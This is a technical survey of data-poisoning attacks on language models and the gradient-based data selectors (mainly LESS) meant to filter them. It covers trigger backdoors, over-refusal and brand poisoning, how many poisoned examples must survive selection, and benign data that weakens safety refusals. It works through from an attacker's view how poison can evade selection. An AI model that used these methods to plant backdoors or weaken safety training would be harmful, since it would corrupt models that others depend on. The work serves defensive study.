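The sum runs over all the altered images. The mismatch is 0 when their combined gradient points in exactly the attacker's direction. As in the one-step estimate behind LESS, if the two gradients point the same way, a training step on the altered images also lowers the loss on the mislabelled otter. Geiping and colleagues prove that the attacker's loss keeps falling if the training gradient stays aligned with the attacker's gradient and the steps are small enough.

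However, the attack optimises alignment at only one set of parameters, while the owner's model passes through many during training. In the paper's measurements on an 18-layer network, alignment on clean data turned negative after the first phase of training, so ordinary training worked against the attacker. With the altered images, alignment stayed positive throughout.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the attack changed 1% of the training images and succeeded in 90% of trials on that network, compared with 42.5% for the earlier method. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, changing 0.05% of them was enough for an 80% success rate. Crafting the images took less than four hours of GPU time.

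Cosine similarity works well for the attacker too. When Geiping and colleagues replaced it with the squared distance between the gradients, which also depends on their size, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 61%.

Success also depended on how well the attacker's copy of the training process resembled the owner's. Owners commonly crop and flip images at random during training. An attacker who ignored this succeeded in 32.5% of trials, and one who accounted for it when crafting the poison succeeded in 91%. On a separate benchmark with smaller changes to the images, poison crafted on one architecture succeeded 45% of the time on the same architecture and 8% on a very different one. Crafting on a mixture of architectures raised the 8% to 35%. A supplier who replicates a text selector has a similar problem if the replica's model or warm-up run differs from the owner's.

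Geiping and colleagues also tested what happens when the owner trains on only part of the data. They removed a random share of the ImageNet training set, clean and poisoned images alike, and trained on the rest. The attack succeeded in all five runs with half the data removed, and in three of five with 70% removed. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate, but the attack clearly didn't need all the altered images. Random removal leaves the poisoned share about the same, so E was close to 1. A selector that ranks poisoned examples lower than clean ones would remove more of them than random removal does, and a budget of 5% removes 95% of the data, far more than either test did.

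### From the attacker's goal to the owner's target

In *Witches' Brew*, the attacker chooses the gradient direction that the poisoned examples must match. LESS instead compares candidates with the gradient of the owner's target set, which is unrelated to the payload. If a supplier made an example that matched this gradient perfectly, LESS would select it, but it would train the model only on the owner's task.

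The image attack also needs only the sum of the poisoned gradients to align with the target gradient, so one altered image can align poorly if others make up for it. LESS scores each candidate separately, so each poisoned example must score high enough on its own to be selected.

One of the image experiments suggests that an attack becomes less effective when it pursues several directions at once. With 1% of the images altered, the success rate per target was 90% for one target image, 65% for two and 36% for four. The target images were unrelated, and each had its own gradient to match. A supplier facing LESS has a different combination of aims, but can also expect a trade-off between them.

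### A gradient that serves two purposes

The example below is a constructed illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement. It uses plain gradients at a single checkpoint.

Suppose a poisoned example's gradient has a component of 0.30 along the target direction and 0.95 along a payload direction at right angles to it. Its length is

√(0.30² + 0.95²) ≈ 0.996

and its cosine similarity with the target is 0.30 / 0.996, or about 0.30. If the lowest-scoring example that the selector keeps has a cosine of 0.20, this one passes comfortably. A training step on it would move the model about three times as far in the payload direction as in the target direction. The one-step estimate is still correct, since the step does lower the target loss. It just doesn't measure what else the step does.

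A clean example with a cosine of 0.30 also has most of its gradient outside the target direction, so a large remainder isn't suspicious in itself. Poisoned examples differ because their remainders share a payload direction and add up when the examples are combined. Suppose a subset has 90 clean and 10 poisoned examples, each with a gradient component of 0.30 along the target and 0.95 outside it. The poisoned examples together contribute 9.5 to the payload direction. If the clean remainders are at right angles to one another and to the payload, each of their directions receives only 0.95. The payload direction then receives ten times as much of the combined update as any clean example's remainder direction, although only a tenth of the subset is poisoned.

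A higher cutoff limits how closely a selected example's gradient can align with the payload direction. If the gradient's cosine with the target is c and the payload direction is at right angles to the target, its cosine with the payload can't exceed √(1 − c²). The table gives this limit and the limit when the payload partly opposes the target (a cosine of −0.5 between them).

| Cosine with the target needed for selection | Highest cosine with a payload at right angles | Highest cosine with a partly opposed payload |
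|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | −0.07 |

At a cutoff of 0.20, the selector rules out almost nothing when the payload is unrelated to the target. At 0.90, any example that passes has less than half of its gradient in the direction of an unrelated payload, and none in the direction of the partly opposed payload.

### What limits the match

The geometry determines which gradients would pass the selector, but a supplier still has to write text that produces one of them. Geiping and colleagues worked with images, so they could change each pixel slightly and track how the gradient changed. Text can only be changed by whole tokens, and replacing one can shift the target component and the payload component together. The response also has to remain readable if a person might inspect it. Some gradients that would pass the selector may not correspond to any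 plausible instruction and response.

The payload may also conflict with the target. If the target set consists of questions with helpful answers, an example that teaches the model to refuse harmless questions tends to raise the loss on those answers. The supplier then has to add enough useful content to outweigh the refusal, which weakens the payload. The attack is still possible, since Ren and colleagues adapted over-refusal poison and raised its enrichment under LESS from just under 2 to more than 5. A payload confined to inputs with a rare trigger should conflict less, because the model can learn it without changing its answers to the target examples.

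Finally, the cutoff depends on the clean candidates. With a budget of 500 examples, it is the score of the 500th-best candidate in the pool. A poisoned example with a cosine of 0.30 is selected if fewer than 500 other candidates score higher, which is more likely when the owner's pool contains few good matches for the target.

### Poisoning instruction tuning by direct insertion

The attacks on instruction tuning in 2023 and 2024 placed poisoned examples directly in the training data, so those examples didn't have to compete with clean candidates for selection.

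In the experiment with a film character's name as the trigger, Wan and colleagues trained a model on ten datasets of about 500 examples each and added 100 poisoned examples, roughly 2% of the total. When the poisoned examples had wrong labels, the model misclassified 92.8% of negative test passages containing the name. When they had correct labels, it misclassified 55.6% with 100 poisoned examples and 77.6% with 400.

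This attack also used gradients, taken from a simple word-counting classifier. Wan and colleagues used them to work out which examples would teach the association most strongly, and favoured texts that would produce a large gradient on the trigger phrase. A large gradient makes an example more influential in training, but it doesn't make LESS more likely to select the example, because LESS doesn't use a gradient's size.

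*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* describes attacks that needed no access to the owner's model. Another language model wrote the poisoned responses for 520 to 5,200 of the 52,000 training examples. One attack trained models to mention a chosen brand, and another trained them to refuse too often. Brand mentions rose with the share of poisoned examples, and among three models of the same family, larger ones learned to mention the brand more readily. The middle-sized model learned over-refusal fastest. Llama-2-7B resisted the brand attack better than two older models of similar size when 5% or less of the data was poisoned.

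In *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker with more access, who can query the owner's model for losses and gradients. They used the gradients to find a short trigger that pushes the model towards a response chosen in advance. Only about 40 training examples, or 1%, contained the trigger. Their results suggest that gradients can guide a search over words even though words can't be changed by tiny amounts, but they were searching for an effective trigger, not for a match with an owner's target task.

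The benefit of gradient access varied a good deal between the two models. With the trigger found by gradient search, the accuracy of Llama-2-7B on negative film reviews was 16.1%, compared with 96.5% for a model trained on clean data. A simple trigger taken from earlier work cut it further, to 3.1%. On Flan-T5-3B, the gradient search trigger cut accuracy to 8.0%, while the simple trigger had no effect.

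| Attack | Goal | Access to the owner's model | Poison in the training data | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Positive verdicts on texts with a trigger phrase | None; a related model instead | 100 examples, about 2% | 55.6% or 92.8% of negative passages misclassified |
| *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* | Brand mentions or needless refusals | None | 520 to 5,200 examples, 1% to 10% | More brand mentions as the share rose; refusals of new harmless questions |
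| Qiang and colleagues | A preset response to a trigger | Losses and gradients | About 40 examples, 1% | Accuracy on negative reviews of 16.1% for Llama-2-7B |

The poison rates in all three attacks are shares of the training data, so they don't measure how much poison a supplier would have to put in a candidate pool. If a selector filters that pool, the number of poisoned examples submitted, multiplied by the fraction selected, must be large enough for the attack to work.

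### How many poisoned examples have to survive

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and datasets grow. Earlier studies reported the poisoned share of the data, which suggests that the number rises with dataset size. The researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size and failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens.

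Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In another experiment, they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

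The number depends on the learning rate, and in the German experiment it fell from 90 to 20 when the rate rose sixteenfold. The order of the data also mattered. The results above come from poison spread randomly through the data, but when Llama was trained on all the poison first, later training on clean data eventually removed the backdoor.

For a selector, these findings shift attention from the share of poison that it removes to the number of poisoned examples that it leaves behind. Souly and colleagues fitted an equation to the Llama results, in which n is the number of training examples and k the number of poisoned ones:

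success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

According to this equation, the attack reaches 80% success with about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. The next table applies the equation to an invented case in which 400 of 100,000 candidates are poisoned and the selector keeps 5,000, assuming that the poisoned examples it keeps are as effective as the average poisoned example.

| E | Survival rate | Poisoned examples kept | Success rate from the equation |
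|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25% | 5 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 10 | 13% |
| 1 | 5% | 20 | 57% |
| 2 | 10% | 40 | 84% |
| 4 | 20% | 80 | 86% |

A selector that discards 90% of the poisoned examples still leaves the attack almost as strong as on the full pool. To stop the attack, it must reduce the number of remaining poisoned examples to below the steep part of the curve, which here lies between about 5 and 40. The percentages are rough because Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same data. They also did not test a selector.

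A supplier can respond by submitting more examples. If 10% survive selection, 400 submissions yield 40 survivors. If the selector cuts that rate to 2.5%, the supplier needs 1,600 submissions to get the same 40. That may take little effort when a language model writes the examples, though a large batch from one source is easier to notice.

When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples into each pretraining batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. If that also holds for fine-tuning, high enrichment (E) would help the attacker because more poisoned examples survive selection. Removing more clean data would help little if the number of surviving poisoned examples stayed the same.

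In one experiment on score-based partial removal, Wan and colleagues trained a model on the poisoned data for two epochs and discarded the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss, which included half of the 100 poisoned ones. The enrichment E was therefore 0.53. After retraining, the model misclassified 35.2% of the negative passages, compared with 92.8% without the filter. Removing half the poison helped more here than it would on the flat part of the Llama curve, possibly because 100 examples were not far above the number the attack needed, or because the filter caught the most effective ones.

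Which poisoned examples survive selection can matter as much as how many do. In another experiment, Wan and colleagues spread 756 poisoned examples over different numbers of training tasks to spoil the model's output on any task whenever the trigger appeared. Scores on unseen tasks dropped by 43 to 46 points when the examples were spread over 36 tasks, but by only 10.6 points when they were in two tasks, barely more than the 8.1-point drop for an unpoisoned model. A selector that keeps only the poisoned examples closest to one narrow target could therefore weaken a payload meant to work on any task, even if it keeps many of them.

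Payloads without a trigger, such as over-refusal, may not follow the near-constant rule. Clean examples rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so few of them compete with the backdoor. Over-refusal competes with every clean example in which the model answers a harmless question, so its strength may depend more on the poisoned share of the subset. If so, a selector that raises this share would matter even if the number of surviving poisoned examples stayed the same.

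## Where ordinary poisoned and unsafe examples land in gradient rankings, 2024 to 2026

Harmful training examples may not be designed for the selector that scores them. They may be poison prepared for direct insertion, or ordinary examples with an unwanted side effect. Their place in a gradient ranking depends on the target set. If the target examples exhibit the payload, training on the poison lowers their loss, so the poison tends to rank high. If the target examples come from an unrelated clean task, the score reflects whatever the poison happens to share with that task, and the poison can rank anywhere. Poison can rank well without being adapted to the selector, since Ren and colleagues measured an enrichment of just under 2 for over-refusal poison before adapting it to LESS.

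### Harmless-looking examples that weaken safety training

Further training on ordinary instruction data can make a chat model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the data contains nothing harmful. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used gradient similarity to find the examples responsible.

The experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model, and two instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, filtered by keyword to remove malicious prompts and refusals. The scoring method was a simplified form of LESS. It compared normalised gradients at the start of training, without a warm-up run, and used only the first ten tokens of each response, which usually show whether the model is refusing. The target set contained ten harmful requests with compliant answers, and a second set paired the same requests with refusals. A candidate's score was its similarity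 to the first set minus its similarity to the second.

He and colleagues trained the model on the 100 highest-scoring examples and then gave it 520 harmful requests. They used GPT-3.5 to measure the share of fully harmful answers, which was zero for the original model. The share was 13.0% after training on 100 random Alpaca examples and 66.5% after training on the selected ones, about the same as the 65.8% from 100 openly harmful examples. On Dolly it was 8.2% for random examples and 53.3% for selected ones, though the second figure had a standard deviation of 17.4 points between runs. One pass over the full dataset gave 34.6% for Alpaca and 44.8% for Dolly. Much of the effect therefore occurred without selection, and the ranking found a small set of examples that could produce it.

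None of these examples were written as poison. In the Alpaca selection, 45 of the 100 asked for a list. When the target set contained hate speech instead of illegal activities, 32 of the 100 were mathematics or unit-conversion questions. Training on 100 random mathematics examples from Alpaca raised the share of harmful responses to 56.3%, and training on 100 random list examples raised it to 39.4%. This is possibly because current safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, and training on answers that open with a list number or a calculation moves those tokens away from a refusal.

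The Alpaca examples that He and colleagues chose with the gradients of Llama-2-7B-Chat also weakened the safety of other models, but less. The table shows each model's share of harmful responses after training on these examples.

| Trained model | Random 100 | Selected 100 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.0% | 66.5% | 53.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28.8% | 61.8% | 33.0 |
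| Llama-3-8B-Chat | 25.9% | 43.3% | 17.4 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 34.2% | 48.8% | 14.6 |

For a supplier with a replica, this suggests that harm measured on one model partly carries over to others. It doesn't show that the same examples would rank highest by another model's gradients.

### Why a harmful target set was not enough

LESS does not subtract similarity to a second set of examples. He et al. also ranked candidates by similarity to the harmful examples alone, which is closer to what LESS does, and that ranking failed. The next table compares the 100 highest-ranked and 100 lowest-ranked examples under both scores.

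| Score | Dataset | Harmful share, top 100 | Harmful share, bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to harmful answers | Alpaca | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Similarity to harmful answers | Dolly | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| The same, minus similarity to refusals | Alpaca | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| The same, minus similarity to refusals | Dolly | 53.3% | 17.5% |

When Dolly examples were ranked by gradient similarity to harmful answers alone, the top-ranked examples did less damage than a random sample, and the bottom-ranked examples did far more. He et al. suspect confounding factors that this similarity doesn't capture. One possible factor is what the harmful answers and the refusals have in common, since both respond to the same requests.

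The arithmetic shows how subtraction would help. Write g for the candidate's normalised gradient, h for the average gradient of the harmful answers and s for that of the refusals. The score is

g · h − g · s = g · (h − s)

so anything that h and s share cancels out. In an invented example with two parameters, let h be (0.8, 0.3) and s be (0.8, −0.3). The first number is the shared part, and the second separates answering from refusing. Candidate A has gradient (0.98, −0.20) and candidate B has (0.20, 0.98).

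| Candidate | g · h | g · (h − s) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | −0.12 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Similarity to the harmful answers puts A first, although a training step on A moves the model towards refusing. Subtraction puts B first.

Examples that teach a payload therefore don't necessarily rank high, even when the target set exhibits that payload. The examples in this experiment had little visible connection with the harmful requests and were only weakly similar to them. Poison written to teach the same behaviour as the target set should match it more closely.

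### What a clean target set might let through

He and colleagues also measured the average cosine similarity between the harmful examples and three kinds of ordinary data. It was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K mathematics problems and about −0.04 for random examples. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so these figures suggest that openly harmful candidates would score close to zero if an owner's target set consisted of lists, mathematics problems or general instructions. LESS computes its gradients differently, so its values would not match exactly. Scores near zero are probably too low for selection unless the pool contains few clean examples of the target task.

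Even without an attacker, and with the selector working as intended, a clean target set can also favour examples that weaken safety. An owner who wants a model to do better at mathematics will use mathematics problems as the target, and LESS will tend to select similar ones. When He and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random GSM8K problems, it gave fully harmful answers to 41.0% of the harmful requests.

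### Gradient length and short answers

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter!*, looked for the same kind of example without any harmful or safe reference set. They assumed that examples which weaken safety are outliers for a safety-trained model, and ranked them by self-influence, the estimated effect of a training step on the example's own loss. This is the dot product of a gradient with itself, or the square of its length:

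self-influence(z) = ∇ℓ(z; θ) · ∇ℓ(z; θ)

The first version of Guan and colleagues' score had the same length bias that Xia and colleagues had found with dot products. More than 90% of the selected examples had exceptionally short answers, and training on them produced a model that answered harmful requests in very few words. They then changed the score to give longer answers more weight.

GPT-4 rated answers to 330 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 1.18, and a model trained on 100 openly harmful examples averaged 3.55.

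| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| 100 chosen with harmful answers and refusals | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| 100 chosen by length-corrected self-influence | 3.47 | 3.71 |
| Whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |

Self-influence did about as well as the method of He and colleagues on Alpaca and somewhat better on Dolly. Training on the whole datasets did little harm, unlike in the earlier paper. The two papers used different requests, judges and measures, so the damage from ordinary fine-tuning is less certain than the ordering of the selected and random subsets.

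LESS ignores the length of a gradient, so it can't detect this warning sign. An example that Guan and colleagues would rank first can appear anywhere in a LESS ranking.

When Guan and colleagues trained the model on random examples grouped by answer length, answers of fewer than four tokens led to exceptionally high harmfulness ratings and far fewer refusals, though the model also became less useful. LESS favoured short examples when selecting data for MMLU, a multiple-choice test. A clean multiple-choice target set may therefore favour data that weakens refusals. This is an inference from separate results, since the LESS experiments measured benchmark scores and started mainly from models without safety training.

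### Poison and target questions on the same topic

In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) tested LESS on deliberately poisoned data, using target sets that exhibit the payload. They took biased responses from earlier research on virtual prompt injection, where a topic serves as the trigger. For each of two topics, Joe Biden and abortion, they poisoned LIMA, a small, curated instruction dataset, with 50 examples whose responses were subtly negative.

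After training on the combined data, which included the poisoned examples, Llama-3.1-8B gave 40% more negative answers about Joe Biden and 60% more about abortion than after training on clean LIMA. The target set for each topic had ten two-choice questions with the negative option as the expected answer.

For Joe Biden, the top 20% of the LESS ranking contained 44% of the poisoned examples, averaged over three training runs. Random ranking would be expected to put 20% of them there. A selector with this ranking and a budget of 20% would keep 22 of the 50, which gives

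E = 0.44 / 0.20 = 2.2

The competing method, f-INE, placed more than 60% of the poisoned examples in its top 20%, an enrichment above 3. Panda and colleagues counted this as a success because they wanted to find and remove the poison, as influence-based detectors are meant to do. An owner who trained on the top-ranked examples instead would get more poison with f-INE than with LESS.

The experiment only partly resembles data selection. Panda and colleagues computed the scores from 100 checkpoints of a model trained on all the poison, whereas a LESS warm-up run normally uses a random 5% of the pool. LESS also usually selects the top 5% of examples, and the amount of poison in the top 20% doesn't determine the amount in the top 5%.

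The set-up also doesn't show why the poisoned examples ranked high. They shared both a topic and a negative attitude with the target questions, and Panda and colleagues added no neutral examples on the same topics for comparison. If the topic mattered more, a clean target set with ordinary questions about politicians could also raise the rank of poisoned examples about one of them. That risk would be lower if the attitude mattered more.

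### How training randomness changes the scores

Influence scores depend on the training run that produces the checkpoints, so they can change with the order of the examples and the random starting values even when the data is the same. Panda and colleagues showed this with a small network trained on images of handwritten digits. They swapped the positions of the first two images of one class and changed nothing else. Established methods, including TracIn, gave the image that was originally first a high influence when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later.

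LESS reduces an example's similarities at all checkpoints to an average, and f-INE compares whole distributions. At each checkpoint, f-INE measures the gradient similarity between the target and a random batch that includes the example, and does the same for a batch without it. This produces two collections of values. The more easily a threshold can separate them, the higher the example's influence. For a given threshold, let α be the rate of one kind of error, assigning a batch without the example to the other group, and β the rate of the opposite error. The influence is

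μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If both error rates are 16%, μ is about 1 + 1 = 2, so the collections are as far apart as two normal curves whose centres differ by two standard deviations. f-INE tries many thresholds and keeps the μ that is largest in size.

Averaging can miss a poisoned response such as a mildly critical short story about Joe Biden's childhood. LESS gave this story an influence score of 0.04. f-INE gave it 2.64 and ranked it in the top 10%, because the similarities included a group of unusually high values at some checkpoints. The two scores use different scales, so only the ranks are comparable.

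The same example could miss the cutoff in one run and pass it in the next, depending on which checkpoints happen to be saved. Suppose an example has a cosine of 0.40 with the target at 5 of 100 checkpoints and zero at the other 95, so its average is 0.02. If the owner saves only four checkpoints at random, there is about an 81% chance of missing all five high values, which would make the average zero. If one of the four has a high value, the average is 0.10, five times the full-run average.

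Panda and colleagues measured this variation on the poisoned LIMA data by dividing the standard deviation of each example's score across three runs by the absolute value of its average score. Averaged over the whole dataset, this ratio was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS. The ratio becomes very large for examples whose average score is close to zero, so it may overstate how much a ranking changes near the top. f-INE was also more stable than LESS when they compared only the highest-ranked examples.

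Three runs is a small sample, but the results suggest treating a survival rate from a single run with caution. The variation between runs also makes a supplier's replica less reliable.

### Corrupted rewards in reinforcement learning

*LESSER* reports an experiment in which gradient selection removed bad data, although the data was noisy and contained no payload. The experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model gives several answers to each problem and becomes more likely to give those that earn higher rewards. Zhang and colleagues replaced the rewards on half the candidate problems with coin flips, then selected problems whose gradients matched those of a target set of competition mathematics problems.

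Both selectors reduced the share of corrupted problems, from 50% of the pool to 27.3% of the selection with full gradients and 29.7% with LESSER's output-layer gradients (E was 0.55 and 0.59, respectively). A rule that prefers problems the model solves about half the time favoured the corrupted ones, because coin flips push their measured success rate towards 50%.

Zhang and colleagues write the losses for instruction tuning and reinforcement learning in one form, which helps to show how far the result carries over:

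loss = −Σ w_t log p(token t | instruction, earlier tokens)

In instruction tuning, the weight w_t is positive for every token of the supplied response, so training always makes that response more likely. In reinforcement learning, the weight also depends on the reward, and is positive for an answer that did better than the model's other attempts and negative for one that did worse. With coin-flip rewards, the sign is random. The same answer can push the parameters in opposite directions after different flips, so on average its gradient has no alignment with the target.

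Instruction-tuning examples with the same payload don't cancel out in this way, because their weights are always positive and their effects add up. The closest equivalent of coin-flip rewards would be responses randomly paired with the wrong instructions. Gradient selection may well remove many of those, but LESSER's instruction-tuning experiments included neither kind of poison. The corruption result is therefore better evidence about careless errors than about attacks.

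### Equal numbers of poisoned examples, unequal harm

The previous section's estimates of attack success treated all surviving poisoned examples as equally effective. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, tested how much the choice of examples matters for backdoors in Llama-3-8B. They kept the model, clean data, trigger, payload and number of poisoned examples fixed, and changed only which poisoned examples they drew from a pool of candidates. Across three payloads, the share of triggered requests that produced the unwanted behaviour ranged from 3% to 80%.

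Influence estimates predicted this difference poorly. One estimate that Muhamed and colleagues tested, gradient cosine, compares each poisoned example's gradient with the gradient of the payload on triggered requests. This corresponds to LESS with a target set that exhibits the payload. In the larger of their two main test series, they trained on the ten sets with the highest cosine scores for each payload. The best attack success among those ten averaged 27% over the three payloads. Ten random sets had an average success of 28%, and the best of the ten averaged 34%.

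Part of the error appeared even when Muhamed and colleagues trained models with one poisoned example at a time. They compared each example's measured effect with the prediction of TRAK, a method that adjusts gradient similarity for the directions in which clean examples already vary. The table gives the rank correlation (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), the number of examples in both the predicted and the measured top 100, and, in the last column, the overlap expected by chance.

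| Payload when the trigger appears | Rank correlation | Shared examples in the top 100 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmless request | +0.52 | 25 | 11 |
| Give a destructive computer command | +0.23 | 19 | 11 |
| Agree to a harmful request | −0.17 | 3 | 12.5 |

For the third payload, the examples with the highest predictions were among the least effective.

Even accurate predictions for single examples would not have been enough, because poisoned examples interact. In a refusal experiment with four poisoned examples, the four that were most effective individually gave an attack success of 49%, while another set of four gave 76%. Four copies of the most effective example gave 0%. Scores for individual examples, including those of LESS, can't represent these interactions. In a test with a much smaller model, TRAK found sets with higher scores when the pool grew from 900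 to 50,000 examples, but attack success fell from 36% to 16%.

The main experiments used between two and nine poisoned examples. Muhamed and colleagues chose the smallest numbers that had a noticeable effect. At these sizes, a single example can determine whether a backdoor forms. The differences would probably be smaller if dozens of poisoned examples remained after selection. Every candidate for the poison sets was poisoned, so these results don't show how poison would rank against clean data.

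An example's rank and its harm are separate quantities, and performance on the target task doesn't reveal the harm either. When He and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 GSM8K problems, accuracy on new problems was 21.0% both for a random selection and for the problems their score ranked as most harmful. The share of fully harmful answers, however, was 41.0% for the random selection and 53.4% for the top-ranked problems. Training on the 100 lowest-ranked problems gave an accuracy of 19.2% and a fully harmful share of 19.4%.

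## Attacks on other scoring and selection rules, 2024 to 2026

Most of the harmful examples discussed so far were not designed to score well with a selector. Research on attacks that are designed to do so has mainly studied rules other than LESS, often for image classifiers. These rules score examples by how much they contribute to a model, how uncertain the model is about them, or how well written they are. The results apply more closely to LESS when the score works in a similar way and the attacker knows no more than a data supplier would.

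### Raising a measured contribution

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributes to a model's predictions. Some researchers have proposed paying data suppliers according to these estimates, which would give suppliers a reason to inflate them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested how much a supplier could inflate these estimates.

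In their payment scheme, the developer ranks the training examples separately for each validation example and pays a fixed sum for each of the top 100, so the attacker's share of the payments equals its share of the top places. A selector that kept the best matches for every target example would work much the same way.

In most tests, the attacker supplied 100 of about 11,000 images and could make only small changes to real ones. It couldn't see the developer's training data, validation set, model parameters or scores. Wang and colleagues designed two attacks for different levels of knowledge:

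- The Shadow Attack assumes that the attacker knows the training method and can obtain similar data. The attacker trains replicas of the developer's model and alters its images to raise their estimated contribution on those replicas.
- The Outlier Attack needs only the predictions of the developer's current model. The attacker makes its examples harder to predict, because many attribution methods give unusual examples high scores.

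The Shadow Attack raised the attacker's share of the payments to between 206% and 456% of its original level, and the Outlier Attack raised it to between 185% and 644%. The table gives the attacker's share in three of the tests.

| Model and data | Unaltered data | Random changes | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 1.12% | 1.17% | 4.67% | 6.68% |
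| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.95% | 1.25% | 2.13% | 1.76% |
| Small text generator, Shakespeare | 0.35% | not tested | not tested | 0.92% |

The attacker supplied about 1% of the images, so the equivalent of E was close to 1 before the attack. The Shadow Attack raised it to roughly 5 on the digits and 2 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, random changes of the same size raised the attacker's share to 1.25%, so the attack's design accounts for only part of the gain there.

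For a supplier facing LESS, the most useful finding is that the attacker's replicas didn't have to be exact. The replicas scored images by the dot product of gradients, while the developer used more elaborate attribution methods. On CIFAR-10, using a smaller network than the developer's reduced the attacker's share from 2.13% to 1.96%.

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why scores computed in advance can remain accurate. Under certain smoothness conditions, changing k of n training examples and retraining the model shifts its influence-function scores by an amount of order k/n. A supplier who contributes a small share of the data therefore changes the scores very little.

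These gains may not carry over to LESS. Examples that are harder to predict usually have longer gradients, and LESS ignores gradient length, which removes much of the Outlier Attack's advantage. The Shadow Attack could have raised its dot products by changing either the length or the direction of the gradients, and the experiments don't separate the two. The altered examples also carried no payload, so the attacker only had to get them selected.

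### Attacks by the party that trains the model

Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, studied an attacker who trains the model and leaves the data unchanged. This attacker might be working with a data vendor and want certain examples to rank first. The influence function that Koh and Liang applied to machine learning is

influence(z, z′) = −∇ℓ(z′; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

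H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss at θ. The gradients and H depend on the parameters, so whoever chooses the parameters can change the ranking of a fixed dataset. The attacker looked for parameters close to those of an honestly trained model, to keep test accuracy about the same.

Yadav and colleagues tried this on linear classifiers that used features from a pretrained image network. They picked 50 training examples from each of three datasets and tried to move each one to the top of the ranking. With an accuracy loss of at most 3%, they succeeded for 64% of the examples on CIFAR-10, 74% on Caltech-101 and 88% on a dataset of pet photographs. Giving the chosen example more weight in ordinary training never put it first within that limit. They also proved that some examples have influence scores that no choice of model can manipulate.

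An ordinary supplier can't carry out this attack on LESS, because the owner runs the warm-up. The finding matters more to an owner who uses someone else's warm-up checkpoints, since normal benchmark accuracy wouldn't rule out a manipulated ranking. But the largest of these classifiers had about 206,000 parameters, and nobody has shown that the same attack works on the LoRA matrices of a language model.

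### Gradient marketplaces

The scoring rule closest to LESS comes from research on markets for gradients, which do not yet operate at scale. *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces* (Song, Galhotra and Mehnaz, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to improve a diagnostic model without collecting patient records from other clinics. The hospital computes a reference gradient from its own records, and the clinics send gradients computed from theirs. A broker decides which gradients to accept and pay for.

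Song and colleagues tested several existing filters, including FLTrust, which weights each gradient by its cosine similarity to the buyer's reference, and MartFL, which groups sellers with similar gradients. Most of the tests had ten sellers, three of them malicious, and half of the malicious sellers' training data contained a backdoor trigger. The values of E in the table are calculated from the two selection rates.

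| Data and filter | Honest sellers accepted | Malicious sellers accepted | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, FLTrust | 98.6% | 96.1% | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 images, MartFL | 62.5% | 42.3% | 0.75 |
| Hospital discharge records, FLTrust | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Hospital discharge records, MartFL | 52.5% | 57.2% | 1.06 |

FLTrust accepted almost everyone. On CIFAR-100, the backdoor worked on 79.8% of images with the trigger, the same as with no filter at all.

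With a minimum similarity of 0.1 or higher, FLTrust accepted at most 4% of the malicious sellers, but accuracy on the 100 classes fell to 1.5% or less, which is close to guessing. Most honest gradients probably fell below the minimum too. LESS wouldn't fail this way because it has no fixed minimum and always fills its budget.

These sellers also have an easier task than a supplier facing LESS. A seller submits the gradient itself, so it can adjust the gradient directly and use benign data in the same gradient to hide the poison. A supplier facing LESS can change only the text, and each example has to be selected on its own. LESS also keeps a much smaller share of the pool than FLTrust does. The acceptance rates therefore don't predict survival rates under LESS, but they show that a gradient can match a trusted reference well enough to be accepted and still install a backdoor.

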